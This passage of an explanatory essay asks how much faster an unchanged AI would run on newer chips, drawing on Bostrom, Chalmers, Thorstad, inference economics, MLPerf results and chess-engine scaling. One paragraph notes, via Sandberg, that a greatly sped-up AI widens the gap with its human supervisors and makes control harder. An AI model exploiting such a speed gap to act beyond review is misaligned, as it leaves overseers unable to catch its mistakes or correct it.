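Computing power per dollar even kept growing at the old rate for the largest machines. Bostrom mentions a supercomputer capable of 3 × 10^12 operations per second, which the US government had ordered for $94 million, or about $185 million in 2025 dollars. Summit, which opened in 2018, cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars and was rated at 2 × 10^17 operations per second. That is sixteen doublings in twenty years for nearly the same money, or one every 15 months. Summit also passed Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain, 10^17, within his forecast period of 2015 to 2024. Two government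 purchases are weak evidence for a general rate, and much of the gain came from GPUs, which were not yet used in supercomputers in 1998.

Forecasts that predicted AI directly from hardware trends did worse. Chalmers reports that Yudkowsky predicted in a 1996 article that a singularity, or runaway growth in machine intelligence, would occur by 2021. Yudkowsky later marked the article as obsolete and gave up the argument from hardware trends.

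### The growing effort behind each doubling

These forecasts all assume that someone keeps paying for the research. Thorstad cites a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the same rate only because the industry did 18 times as much research.

Bloom and co-authors define research productivity as output divided by input. Output is the yearly percentage growth in transistors per chip. Input is spending on research and development divided by the wages of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

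The size of the decline depends on this choice of output. A 40% improvement added 1,400 transistors to the best circuit of 1972 and would add 46 billion to that of 2022, so productivity measured in transistors added has risen enormously. The percentage is the better measure for an unchanged AI, because its speedup depends on the proportional improvement in its hardware. A more serious problem is that research budgets also pay for work on energy use, reliability and new circuit designs. If the share of such work has grown, the measured decline overstates how much harder it has become to fit more transistors on a chip.

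Factories have also become more expensive. In 1998, Bostrom put the cost of a modern one at over $2 billion. Bajarin's estimate of $28 to 30 billion for an N2 and A16 factory is about 14 times as high, or roughly seven times after inflation, though the two factories may differ in size. Bostrom warned that progress could slow once funding levelled off, "as it sooner or later will".

A simple model shows by how much. Let N be the number of transistors per chip and E the research effort, and suppose that

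(dN/dt) / N = r E N^(−β)

where r is a constant and β measures how much harder progress gets as chips improve. At one doubling every two years, the 43 years from 1971 to 2014 contain about 21 doublings. An 18-fold rise in effort over that period means that each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before, which makes β about 0.19.

If effort now stayed constant, N would grow 14-fold in ten years instead of 32-fold, and about 80-fold in twenty years instead of 1,000-fold. Progress would slow but continue for decades. The calculation starts from a doubling every two years, which is faster than the current pace, and leaves out physical limits, so the comparison between constant and growing effort matters more than the totals.

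Demand for AI probably helps pay for this effort at present. Sales of AI chips rose 16-fold in under three years, and Nvidia and TSMC can both spend part of that income on research and new factories. If AI spending levelled off, research might too, and an owner hoping for faster chips could then face slower chip improvement as well as a flat budget.

### If AIs did the research

AI systems might supply the growing research effort themselves. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made this argument in 1985, and Yudkowsky put it briefly in 1996: "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." Chalmers quotes Yudkowsky and calls the result a speed explosion.

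Suppose that AIs as capable as human engineers take over the design of chips, and that they run on the chips they design. They need two years for the first doubling. They then think twice as fast, so two years' worth of work takes them one year, and the next doubling takes six months. The total time is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After t years the AIs run at 4 / (4 − t) times their original speed, which becomes infinite at t = 4.

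Bostrom's unchanged AI has no such feedback, so its fourth doubling takes as long as its first. The AI's program could be the same in both cases, because a speed explosion requires only that the AI's owners put it to work on chips, not that it become cleverer. Chalmers therefore treats the speed explosion as independent of Good's intelligence explosion, although he thinks the two would reinforce each other.

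Chalmers accepts that physics limits speed, and claims only that the process might bring speed close to that limit. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that conventional chips on a fixed power supply have room for seven or eight more doublings in speed. The useful question is how quickly AIs could achieve those doublings.

Thorstad argues that falling research productivity would slow any process of this kind. Good ideas become harder to find because researchers use up the easy ones first, and AI researchers would have the same problem. He adds that even a small decline becomes very large when compounded over many rounds of improvement.

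The decline that Thorstad cites for chips is too slow to stop the acceleration. Each doubling takes 14% more research than the one before, but the AIs doing the research have become twice as fast. The time per doubling therefore falls to 57% of the previous time instead of 50%, and all the doublings together take 4.7 years instead of 4. The acceleration would stop only if each doubling took at least twice as much research as the one before. That may happen close to the physical limits, but it did not happen between 1971 and 2014.

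A step that faster thinking cannot shorten has a much larger effect. Suppose one of the two years needed for each doubling is spent on physical work. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, but never less than one year. Their total time no longer approaches a limit, so there is no explosion.

| Speed reached | Human engineers | Speed explosion | 14% more research per doubling | One year of physical work per doubling |
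|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 4 years | 3 years | 3.1 years | 3.5 years |
| 16 times | 8 years | 3.8 years | 4.2 years | 5.9 years |
| 256 times | 16 years | 4.0 years | 4.6 years | 10 years |

Thorstad also makes this argument, and it is his better one. An industry, like an algorithm, cannot run faster than its slowest part allows. Better hardware requires people to mine materials, build factories and equipment, and supply energy, and he finds it implausible that all of this could suddenly become thousands of times more efficient. If even a tenth of TSMC's lead time of about six years is physical work, infinitely fast designers would still need about seven months for each new process. The true share is surely much larger, since the lead time includes building the factory and bringing it up to full production.

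Physical experiments take time as well. Engineers develop a process by making test wafers, measuring the faults and adjusting the machines, and each wafer spends months in the factory. Simulation can replace some of these experiments, and a faster AI could learn more from each one. Manufacturers also work on several processes at once, so new ones arrive more often than every six years. AIs could work on even more at once, but they cannot run on a new chip until a factory has made it. If they planned many generations ahead, they would also have to do so without the lessons learned from the generations in between.

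AIs could avoid the wait for new factories by designing better chips for existing processes. This loop would be much faster, but its potential gains are smaller. Removing all the overhead from a chip like the H100 would make it nearly five times as energy-efficient, which is a little over two doublings. Any further doublings on the same power supply would need better transistors, shorter number formats or a different kind of hardware.

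Another problem is that the first doubling may produce more AI researchers instead of faster ones, because new chips now gain mostly circuits and hardly any clock speed. Solomonoff considered this possibility too, and Chalmers calls it a population explosion. Twice as many researchers usually achieve less than twice as much, because some duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

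### Chalmers's replies

Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to runaway growth. He answers that small differences in design ability can lead to large differences in the result. His example is Alan Turing, who on this view was only slightly more able than an average person, yet designed a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that Turing's talent for design may have been far from average. Both objections seem right, but neither affects the speed explosion, which does not depend on better designers.

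A 2018 post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy suggests that returns might diminish far more sharply. If a machine's rate of improvement rose only with the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly. The post offers this as a possibility and supports it with evidence from computer chess, but not from chip research. The semiconductor figures point to much milder diminishing returns, at least when the extra research comes from more people and money.

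In a later reply to critics, Chalmers argues that even if AI software were already close to the best possible, faster and more numerous AIs could come close to superintelligence. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project achieved in five years.

To do five years of thinking in one second, a team would have to think about 158 million times as fast, which takes 27 doublings. That is about 20 more than conventional chips are likely to allow on a fixed power supply. The Manhattan Project also spent much of its time building reactors and factories and producing nuclear material, and nobody could do that in a second by thinking faster. A speedup of a few hundred times would still let an AI do a year of thinking in a day or two.

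### AI in chip design so far

AI already does some chip design. Google reported in 2021 that a learning system could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, a task that took engineers months, and that it had used the system for its own AI chips. Other researchers disputed whether the layouts were better than those from existing design software, and Google defended its results. In 2022 Nvidia reported that a similar system had designed addition circuits up to 25% smaller than those from a standard design tool, at the same speed. The system designed nearly 13,000 of the circuits in Nvidia's H100 generation.

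Both results are gains in single steps of the design process, reported by companies about their own tools. An adder is a very small part of a chip, so making it 25% smaller makes the whole chip only slightly smaller. Saving months on the layout helps a company release a chip sooner, but TSMC spends most of the five to seven years it needs for a new process on other work.

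## How much faster an unchanged model runs on a newer chip

A new chip speeds up an unchanged AI only as far as the AI's program can use it. For language models, the most widely used AI systems, a chip's peak number of operations per second is a poor predictor of how fast a single copy of the model runs.

### One token at a time

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce a token, the chip multiplies a list of numbers by one matrix of parameters after another, through dozens of layers, and ends with a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Each token depends on the one before, so the model cannot write two at once.

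Every token needs all the parameters that are active for it. A GPU has far too little memory on the die to hold billions of parameters, so it fetches them again for each token from the high-bandwidth memory beside it. This sets a lower bound on the time:

time per token ≥ bytes read / memory bandwidth

Nvidia's H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so it takes 21 milliseconds to read a model with 70 billion parameters stored in one byte each. At one full read per token, it can generate at most 48 tokens per second for one user. The B200 reads 8 terabytes per second, which raises the limit to about 114. Real chips fall short of their rated bandwidth, and Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, assumes that they sustain 75% of it, which would give 36 tokens per second on the H100 and 86 on the B200.

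The arithmetic takes almost no time by comparison. Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes 1.4 × 10^11 operations. The H100 performs 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so it finishes them in 0.07 milliseconds. Its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. A chip with ten times as many arithmetic circuits and the same memory would generate tokens no faster for a single user.

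Epoch AI measured a doubling time of 4 years for bandwidth, which amounts to a sixfold gain over a decade (between fourfold and tenfold, given the uncertainty), compared with 20-fold for operations per second. From the H100 to the B200, however, bandwidth and 16-bit matrix arithmetic rose by similar amounts, 2.4-fold and 2.2-fold respectively.

Arithmetic speed still increases more than memory speed when the owner switches to shorter number formats. The B300 performs seven times as many operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic as the H100 does in 8-bit. Storing the parameters in 4 bits halves the bytes to read. At 8 terabytes per second, that would allow about 230 tokens per second, or 4.8 times the H100's limit. But a factor of 2 in that gain comes from rounding the parameters, which changes the model.

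When a model reads a long document, unlike when it writes one, the chip has all the tokens from the start. It can process them together, loading the parameters once for thousands of tokens, so reading speed depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. On a newer chip, an unchanged model may therefore read a report much faster than before but write a summary of it only somewhat faster.

### Many users at once

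Operators put the idle circuits to work by serving many users together. The chip reads each matrix once and applies it to the latest token of every user in the batch. For a batch of b users on one chip, Erdil gives the time per token as the larger of two terms:

time per token = max(pN / B, 2Nb / C)

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth and C the number of operations per second. The first term is the time spent reading the parameters, which does not depend on the number of users, b. Extra users therefore do not slow the chip down until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, at b = pC/(2B). For the 70-billion-parameter model on an H100, that is about 300 users. Each user gets 48 tokens per second whether there is one user or 300, so the chip's total output rises from 48 to about 14,000 tokens per second.

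Real batches don't work this well, partly because of the KV cache. This cache holds intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation, and the chip rereads it for each new token. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, Erdil puts the cache at 360 kilobytes per token. A user with 100,000 tokens of text therefore needs a 36-gigabyte cache, which takes one H100 about 11 milliseconds to read. Once a batch has more than seven such users, the chips spend longer reading caches than parameters. Each user has a separate cache, so adding more users then slows everyone down.

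The other complication affects mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their parameters into blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. This makes the model much faster for a single user. In a batch, though, different users need different experts. If each token uses one in 32 experts at random, a batch of 32 users needs about 64% of the experts and a batch of 100 needs 96%, so the chip has to read nearly the whole model.

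Suppose a new chip can do twice as much arithmetic per second as the old one and has enough memory for twice as many users, but has the same bandwidth. With short conversations, the operator can serve twice as many people and charge each of them less, but nobody gets an answer sooner. Much of what companies advertise as faster hardware lowers the cost of running each copy of an AI without making any copy run faster.

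### Spreading a model over many chips

To get a faster answer, an owner can divide the parameters among several chips, which read their shares at the same time. Eight H100s would raise the limit from 48 tokens per second to about 380 if they could work independently. But each chip holds only part of every matrix, so after each multiplication the chips have to combine their partial results before any of them can start the next. In the usual design, a layer has four multiplications in sequence, so chips running Llama 3 70B, Meta's 80-layer model, have to combine results 320 times for every token.

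In a simple version of Erdil's model, a message between neighbouring chips takes one microsecond, and the time per token on n chips is

time per token = 320 × 2 µs × (√n − 1) + pN / (nB)

Adding chips shortens the time spent reading weights from memory but lengthens the time spent exchanging data between chips. Llama 3 70B in 16-bit format runs fastest on 26 H100s, at 234 tokens per second, and a 27th would slow it down.

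With the number of chips that gives the highest speed, the time per token varies roughly with the cube root of the time one chip would need to read the model. Doubling the memory bandwidth therefore cuts the time per token by only about a fifth. For the 8-bit version of the model, using the B200's bandwidth in the formula instead of the H100's raises the top speed from about 310 to 440 tokens per second, a gain of 43%, compared with 140% on a single chip.

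Erdil's full model also includes other delays, such as 6.8 microseconds to start each exchange and 4 microseconds to start each multiplication. Over 320 steps these add up to 3.5 milliseconds per token, so even infinitely fast memory would allow no more than about 290 tokens per second. Faster links and better communication software would help more than faster memory.

Erdil used the full model to compare three generations of Nvidia GPUs running the same 8-bit Llama 3 70B. The top speed is 105 tokens per second on the V100 of 2017, 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100 of 2022. From the V100 to the H100, 16-bit matrix arithmetic became about eight times as fast, but Llama's top speed rose only 45%. The larger gain was in the number of GPUs needed to reach top speed, which fell from 102 V100s to 24 H100s.

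If the owner instead holds the cost per token constant, speed rises by around 25% per generation. With a new generation every two and a half years, speed would take nearly eight years to double, and the sixteenfold speedup in Bostrom's example would take 31 years.

These calculated speeds agree fairly well with what companies achieved in practice. In 2024, the fastest provider using Nvidia chips served Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second. Erdil left open whether Nvidia's Blackwell chips would continue the trend. They could do better because a Blackwell rack links 72 GPUs directly, while an H100 server links only 8, and messages between servers take much longer than messages within one.

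Speed also gets very expensive near the limit. Erdil's efficient arrangement for Llama 3.1 405B, a model almost six times as large, uses 8 H100s to serve 58 users at 61 tokens per second each, for $1.31 per million tokens. Reaching the top speed of 122 tokens per second takes 48 H100s serving one user, which costs nearly $220 per million tokens at the $2 an hour that Erdil assumes for each GPU. Few owners would pay that much for the full speed, but they could presumably get most of the increase for much less.

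### Guessing several tokens ahead

Operators can also use the idle arithmetic capacity to generate a single user's text faster. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model generates a draft of the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model gives a draft token probability p and the small one gave it probability q, the program keeps the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token in a way that corrects for the difference between the two models. Any given text is exactly as likely as if the large model had written it alone, so the method changes only the speed.

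If each guess has an 80% chance of acceptance, a round of four guesses yields an average of

(1 − 0.8^4) / (1 − 0.8) = 2.95 tokens

If the small model takes a tenth as long per token as the large one, the round lasts 1.4 times as long as an ordinary pass, and text appears 2.1 times as fast. Erdil measured acceptance rates between 70% and 90% for Llama models and also arrived at a speedup of about two.

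Speculative decoding lets a single user benefit from growth in operations per second, because the chip can then check longer runs of guesses from the small model. The benefit soon levels off, because one wrong guess invalidates every guess after it. At 80% acceptance, a round yields at most 5 tokens on average, however many the small model guesses.

### The same model on successive chips

The main public measurements that keep the model constant come from MLPerf Inference, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Chipmakers and server companies run specified models on their own machines and submit the results, which MLCommons publishes about every six months. Few models have a long record because MLCommons keeps changing the tests. In the April 2026 round, it added or updated five of the eleven data-centre tests (MLCommons, 2026).

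Llama 2 70B has one of the longer ones. Submitters may use fewer bits for its numbers as long as its scores on a set of questions are at least 99.9% of the 32-bit original's. MLPerf treats a model as the same if its output is almost equally good, a looser condition than Bostrom's. The table shows each system's total divided by its number of GPUs. The H100 result is the one quoted by Microsoft, and the results for the other chips come from Nvidia and its later table.

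| GPU | Round | Tokens per second per GPU | Relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2024 | 3,066 | 1× |
| H200 | April 2025 | 4,374 | 1.4× |
| B200 | April 2025 | 12,357 | 4.0× |
| GB300 | 2026 | 15,779 | 5.1× |

The largest speedup, from the H200 to the B200, is a factor of 2.8. The B200 ran the model in 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 does not support, so part of the gain came from lower numerical precision. In theory, going from 8-bit arithmetic on the H200 to 4-bit on the B200 should have made the model run more than four times as fast.

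The same change of chip made the language model Mixtral 8x7B run 2.1 times as fast and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL 1.6 times as fast. Llama 3.1 405B ran 3.4 times as fast per GPU on the GB200, another Blackwell product. Nvidia also reports a 30-fold speedup for that model, but this compares a rack of 72 GPUs with a server of eight, so a factor of nine comes from the number of GPUs.

All of these results count the tokens that a machine produces for all users together. MLPerf sets only a minimum speed for each user. Its interactive test of Llama 2 70B requires the first token within 450 milliseconds and then at least 25 tokens per second for each user. Eight B200s achieved 3.1 times the throughput of eight H200s on this test, so they could serve about three times as many people at the required speed, though each person might not have noticed any difference.

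In the same tests, throughput falls when responses must be faster. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists a record of 12,934 tokens per second per GPU for Llama 2 70B with no time limit and 7,856 in the interactive test, or 39% less. The interactive rate is enough for one GPU to serve about 310 users at 25 tokens per second each.

Microsoft's test of a Blackwell rack is an even clearer example of hardware making copies of a model cheaper to run. Microsoft ran Llama 2 70B on 18 virtual machines in parallel, each with four GPUs, for a combined 865,000 tokens per second, a result MLCommons did not verify. Running the machines in parallel raised the total output but did not make any single answer arrive sooner.

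According to ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1*, Nvidia reported in November 2026 that a rack of its Rubin GPUs running Kimi K3, a large open model, delivered over ten times as much throughput per watt as a GB300 rack at the same response speed. MLCommons had not yet confirmed this preliminary result. If it holds up, each watt can support over ten times as many copies of the model, with each copy responding at the same speed as before.

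### How much of the gain is software

Engineers also keep improving the software that runs a given model on a given chip. Comparing the same chip's results across benchmark rounds separates these software gains from gains due to better hardware.

Software can matter more than a new chip. Nvidia reports that the GB300 ran DeepSeek-R1, a large mixture-of-experts reasoning model, up to 2.7 times as fast in April 2026 as it had six months earlier on MLPerf's server test, which limits response times. The company credits software alone. Index.vn gives a rise from 2,907 to 8,064 tokens per second per GPU on that test, and a smaller rise, from 5,842 to 9,821, with no time limit. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* lists several of the methods used, including merging small steps into one, predicting more than one token per pass, and using separate GPUs for reading prompts and generating output.

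Software updates yield smaller speedups for smaller models on chips that engineers already know well. Lambda, a cloud company, sped up Llama 3.1 8B by up to 9% on the same B200 hardware over six months. The H100's gain was in between, at up to 1.5 times on Llama 2 70B in the year to April 2025. That is more than the H200's advantage over the H100 in the table, so newer software may account for some or all of the apparent difference between those two chips.

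Lambda also ran OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on the B200 and the GB300 with identical software, which makes this the cleanest hardware comparison available. The GB300 was 29% faster. In Nvidia's table for Llama 2 70B, the GB300 is 27% faster per GPU than the GB200.

Rubin brought a larger speedup. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports that, by Nvidia's account, Rubin ran 2.5 to 3.7 times as fast as the GB300 in September 2026. But the chip draws 2,300 watts, against 1,400 for the GB300, so throughput per watt improved by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3. The 2.5-fold speedup is for DeepSeek-R1 and the 3.7-fold speedup is for Qwen3-VL, which handles both images and text, according to electrikman.ru's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (2026).

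According to MLCommons figures in the same article, the best server result per chip for DeepSeek-R1 by September 2026 was 5.7 times the best of September 2025. Software improvements on the GB300 in the first six months account for a factor of 2.7. The remaining factor of 2.1 comes from Rubin, shorter number formats and any further software improvements. An owner who kept the same chips could therefore have had at least 57% of the year's gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

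This kind of tuning doesn't alter the model's parameters, so the model is unchanged in the usual sense. The tuning fits Bostrom's scenario less well, because the programmers there have stopped work. An owner who only moved the old program to new chips would miss the software gains and might not get the full hardware gain, since using new circuits often requires new code.

Submitters also choose which tests to enter. The Decoder notes that in April 2026 AMD submitted nothing for DeepSeek-R1, the test on which Nvidia had its strongest results. MLPerf is therefore better evidence of how one company's successive chips compare than of which company's chips are fastest.

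### Chips built for low latency

Chip designers can shorten the wait for memory by keeping the parameters on the die, next to the arithmetic circuits. The American company Groq makes such chips for running language models. Erdil reports that each reads up to 80 terabytes per second, 24 times as much as an H100. Each holds only about 230 megabytes, however, so a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters needs more than 300 of them, while it fits on a single H100. Groq runs such a model by passing each token from chip to chip, as on an assembly line, with many users' tokens on the line at once.

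In 2024, Groq's service was generally two to three times as fast for each user as the fastest provider on Nvidia chips, using memory 24 times as fast. This is about the gain that Erdil's formula predicts, the cube root of 24, or 2.9. Even with the faster memory, the time spent moving results between chips limits the speed.

A larger chip avoids some of those transfers. Cerebras makes a single chip out of a whole wafer, so signals that would otherwise travel between dozens of separate chips stay on one piece of silicon. The chip's own memory holds only tens of gigabytes, so the largest models have to be spread over several chips.

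Designers can go further and build the parameters into the circuits, so the chip never has to fetch them. It can then run only one model. Most buyers would see this as a serious drawback, because a better model may come out before the chip has paid for itself, but it hardly matters to an owner who never intends to change the model. But larger models need more silicon, and moving to a better manufacturing process means designing and making the chip again.

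All three designs place the parameters closer to the circuits that use them. This gives a large one-time speedup, as the introduction of matrix circuits did. After that, further speedups again depend on how quickly manufacturers improve on-chip memory, wiring and the links between chips.

### When the AI has to wait

An AI that does useful work seldom spends all its time computing. An AI programmer, for example, has to wait for test programs to finish, for websites to respond and for people to approve its changes. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a task that doesn't get faster limits the speedup of the whole. If computation takes a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, the overall speedup is

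1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If computation takes 80% of the running time and a new chip does it ten times as fast, the model runs 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times as fast overall. The 2.4-fold column in the table corresponds to the gain in bandwidth from the H100 to the B200.

| Share of time spent computing | 2.4 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 16 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
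| 50% | 1.4× | 1.8× | 1.9× | 2× |
| 80% | 1.9× | 3.6× | 4.0× | 5× |
| 95% | 2.2× | 6.9× | 9.1× | 20× |

Each improvement also makes the next one less valuable. After the tenfold speedup in computation, the AI that used to spend 80% of its time computing spends only 29%. Another tenfold speedup in computation would then make the AI just 1.35 times as fast.

The owner can fill the waiting time by giving the AI several tasks at once. It then finishes more tasks in a day, but each one still takes as long. To finish a single task sooner, the owner has to shorten the waits. A newer chip may help when the AI is waiting for another program, though many such programs run on ordinary processors, whose clock speeds have hardly risen in twenty years. It doesn't help when the AI is waiting for a person or a laboratory experiment. If waiting makes up a fifth of a year's work, Bostrom's sixteenfold faster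 AI takes three months to finish it instead of 23 days.

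## What an unchanged system achieves with more computation

Suppose an AI is as able as a good human researcher, and new hardware makes it run 52 times as fast, so that a project that used to take it a year now takes a week. That is between five and six doublings of speed. The AI is clearly more useful, but people disagree about whether it is also more capable, and part of that disagreement is only about what "capable" means.

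### A year's work in a week

Bostrom would call this AI weakly superintelligent, while Chalmers, who doesn't count speed as intelligence, would say it is no more intelligent than before. They disagree only about what counts as intelligence. Given the same information, the AI finishes in a week a project that used to take it a year, with the same insights and the same mistakes.

The second position is harder to defend when there is a deadline. Elsewhere in his paper, Chalmers stipulates that intelligence should be judged wholly by behaviour, meaning the outputs a system produces or would produce. After one week, the old machine has produced the start of a project and the new machine a finished one, so a judge who sees only the outputs will rate the faster AI higher. Speed will affect the rating unless the judge gives each machine as long as it needs.

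In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter argues that the effect of speeding up an AI depends on whether its environment speeds up too. If both speed up equally, as they would if the AI lived in a simulated world on the same computer, nothing changes between them, and only an outside observer would notice. If only the AI speeds up, it can think longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it receives less information per hour of thought. In our example, it has a year to think about a week's worth of replies, news and measurements. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to what anyone can do with so little information. He therefore concludes that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion.

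Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that how much faster thinking would speed up research depends on the field. Progress in theoretical mathematics depends almost entirely on how fast people think, so a year of it might fit into a week. Astronomers have to wait for telescope time, so he thinks doubling their thinking speed would do little to speed up their research. Most research lies in between. Yudkowsky points out that most laboratories close overnight so staff can sleep, which implies that researchers hold up the work more than instruments do.

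That argument supports a modest speedup well, but it only weakly supports a factor of 52. Equipment that researchers use for eight hours a day can run for three times as long, and beyond that a faster thinker has to wait for it. Yudkowsky expects investment in faster instruments once instruments become the bottleneck, but he accepts that building them would take longer than writing a better algorithm.

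He also explains why a fast mind differs from a large team. Some discoveries must be made in sequence because each builds on the last, and he calls the length of such a sequence its serial causal depth. Fifty-two copies of the AI at the old speed perform as many steps in a week as one copy at the new speed, but none of them can follow a line of thought for longer than a week. If the project depends on a long sequence of such discoveries, only the fast copy will finish it on time.

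For people outside the machine, the main difference is that the result arrives 51 weeks early. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) takes up Bostrom's suggestion that the value of a discovery is only the value of having the solution sooner than it would otherwise have come. By that measure, the speedup is worth little if nobody needs the result until next year, but a great deal if the result would otherwise come too late, like a weather forecast that takes years to compute. The value can also jump when a program becomes fast enough to meet a deadline. An airbag's control unit has to decide within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, so a program that takes a second is useless for this, however good its decision.

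Supervision gets harder too. A manager who reviewed the year-long project once a week would have to review the new one about every three hours, day and night, to catch mistakes at the same stage. Sandberg calls such a mismatch a cybernetic gap, and thinks that growing gaps make it harder for people to control their machines.

So far the AI has used its speed to finish the same project sooner. Its owner could instead let it work for the whole year, which would give it 52 years' worth of thought. Whether it could solve problems that it couldn't solve with one year's worth is an empirical question.

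Hutter notes that many AI programs are "anytime algorithms", which give better results the longer they run. How much better depends on the task. A program that plays tic-tac-toe soon finds a perfect strategy, and further computation adds nothing. A program could also play chess perfectly by searching every continuation to the end of the game, but no real computer can do that. Chess programs can therefore keep improving with more computation, and people have measured by how much.

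### Chess engines on faster and slower machines

Chess players are rated on the Elo scale, on which only differences between ratings matter. A player who is rated d points above an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

A chess program, or engine, searches through positions that could arise and picks the move that leads to the best ones. If looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions by b, an engine that searches N positions can look about log N / log b moves ahead. Doubling the computation therefore adds a fixed amount of depth. If every extra move of depth added the same number of rating points, every doubling would also add a fixed number of points.

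The online author hippke tested this with Rebel 6, a chess engine from the 1990s. In 1996 a Swedish rating list put it at 2,415 points on a 90-megahertz Pentium. In a comment on *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021), he reports running it on a rented modern server against Stockfish 13, one of the best engines of 2021. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest, which puts it 941 points below Stockfish, give or take 63. Stockfish was rated at 3,630 with that amount of computation, so Rebel's rating was 2,689. Rebel had gained 274 points from about 200 times as much computation, or 36 per doubling. At that rate, an engine would score 55% against a copy of itself on a machine half as fast.

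The figure of 274 is rough because it combines a rating from 1996 with one from about 25 years later, and any drift in the rating scale over that time would change it.

Newer engines gain more from each doubling of computation. When hippke gave Stockfish 3, from 2013, eight times as much computation, it gained 189 points, or 63 per doubling. Two of his results imply a gain of about 96 points per doubling for Stockfish 13. It was 941 points stronger than Rebel 6 with equal computation, and it fell to Rebel's level when it searched only about 20,000 positions per move. That was roughly 1/875 of what it had searched in the long match, a difference of nearly ten doublings.

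| Engine | Change in computation | Change in rating | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | about 200 times as much | +274 | 36 |
| Stockfish 3 | 8 times as much | +189 | 63 |
| Stockfish 13 | about 1/875 as much | −941 | 96 |

These are averages over long ranges, and the gain from each doubling shrinks as an engine gets more computation. In a curve that hippke drew from data on Stockfish 8 and another engine, Houdini 3, the gain per doubling approaches zero. This makes sense for a game with a perfect strategy, since a deeper search changes the choice of move less and less often. But diminishing returns can't explain why Rebel gained so little, because Rebel was playing at a much lower level than either version of Stockfish. Each engine seems to have its own curve, which more computation doesn't change, and better engines go on gaining for longer.

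A new engine on an old computer also beats an old engine on a new one. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13 to play equally well, but good desktop processors became only about eight times as fast between 2013 and 2021. Stockfish 13 on the older machine would therefore have about four times the computation it needed to match Stockfish 3 on the newer one. The margin is similar for Rebel, which needed 800 times as much computation as Stockfish 13, while its newer machine provided only 200 times as much as its old one.

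In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, it used 480 chips built specially for chess. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that the chess program Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 486 processor sold in 1994. It would have been rated about 3,000 on a typical 1997 PC, compared with 3,400 on modern hardware.

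The tests of Stockfish 3 are less reliable than the long match with Rebel. hippke used games of 30 seconds or less and recommends at least 100 of them for a useful result. Matches between versions of the same engine also exaggerate differences. Version 13 rated 631 points above version 3 in the Stockfish team's own matches, but only 379 points above it on a list that compares many engines.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

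A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it writes, apart from the extra arithmetic needed to reread a long text. With fixed parameters, the only way to use much more computation on a problem is to have the model write more.

One option is to let the model reason for longer. It writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each step can use the results of earlier ones. This adds serial depth, in Yudkowsky's sense, so the owner must either wait longer for the answer or use hardware that generates each token faster.

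The owner can also run the same problem many times and keep the best answer. Because the program picks each token partly at random, the attempts differ. If each one succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 10% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. The attempts can run in parallel, so this method benefits fully from hardware that serves more users at once without answering any of them sooner. New chips mostly provide this kind of improvement.

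But one correct answer among a hundred is no use unless someone can tell which it is. The owner could take the most common answer, which works if the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. A model that is right 1% of the time usually doesn't. Checking each answer works only if the checker hardly ever accepts a wrong one. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 10 are correct and about 50 wrong ones get through, so only about one accepted answer in six is right. A million attempts would give the same proportion.

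Mathematics has an unusually good checker in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small program at its core, the kernel, verifies every step. Without such a checker, checking answers can take more work than producing them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a competing project in which thirty expert referees had to review 39 proofs written in ordinary language, with two or three referees for each. They could not keep up with a search that produced thousands of candidate proofs.

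Another approach is to choose problems whose solution is an object that a computer can test, such as a graph with a certain property. But in July 2026 the organisers of one such collection removed two problems because their checking programs could not identify correct solutions reliably enough.

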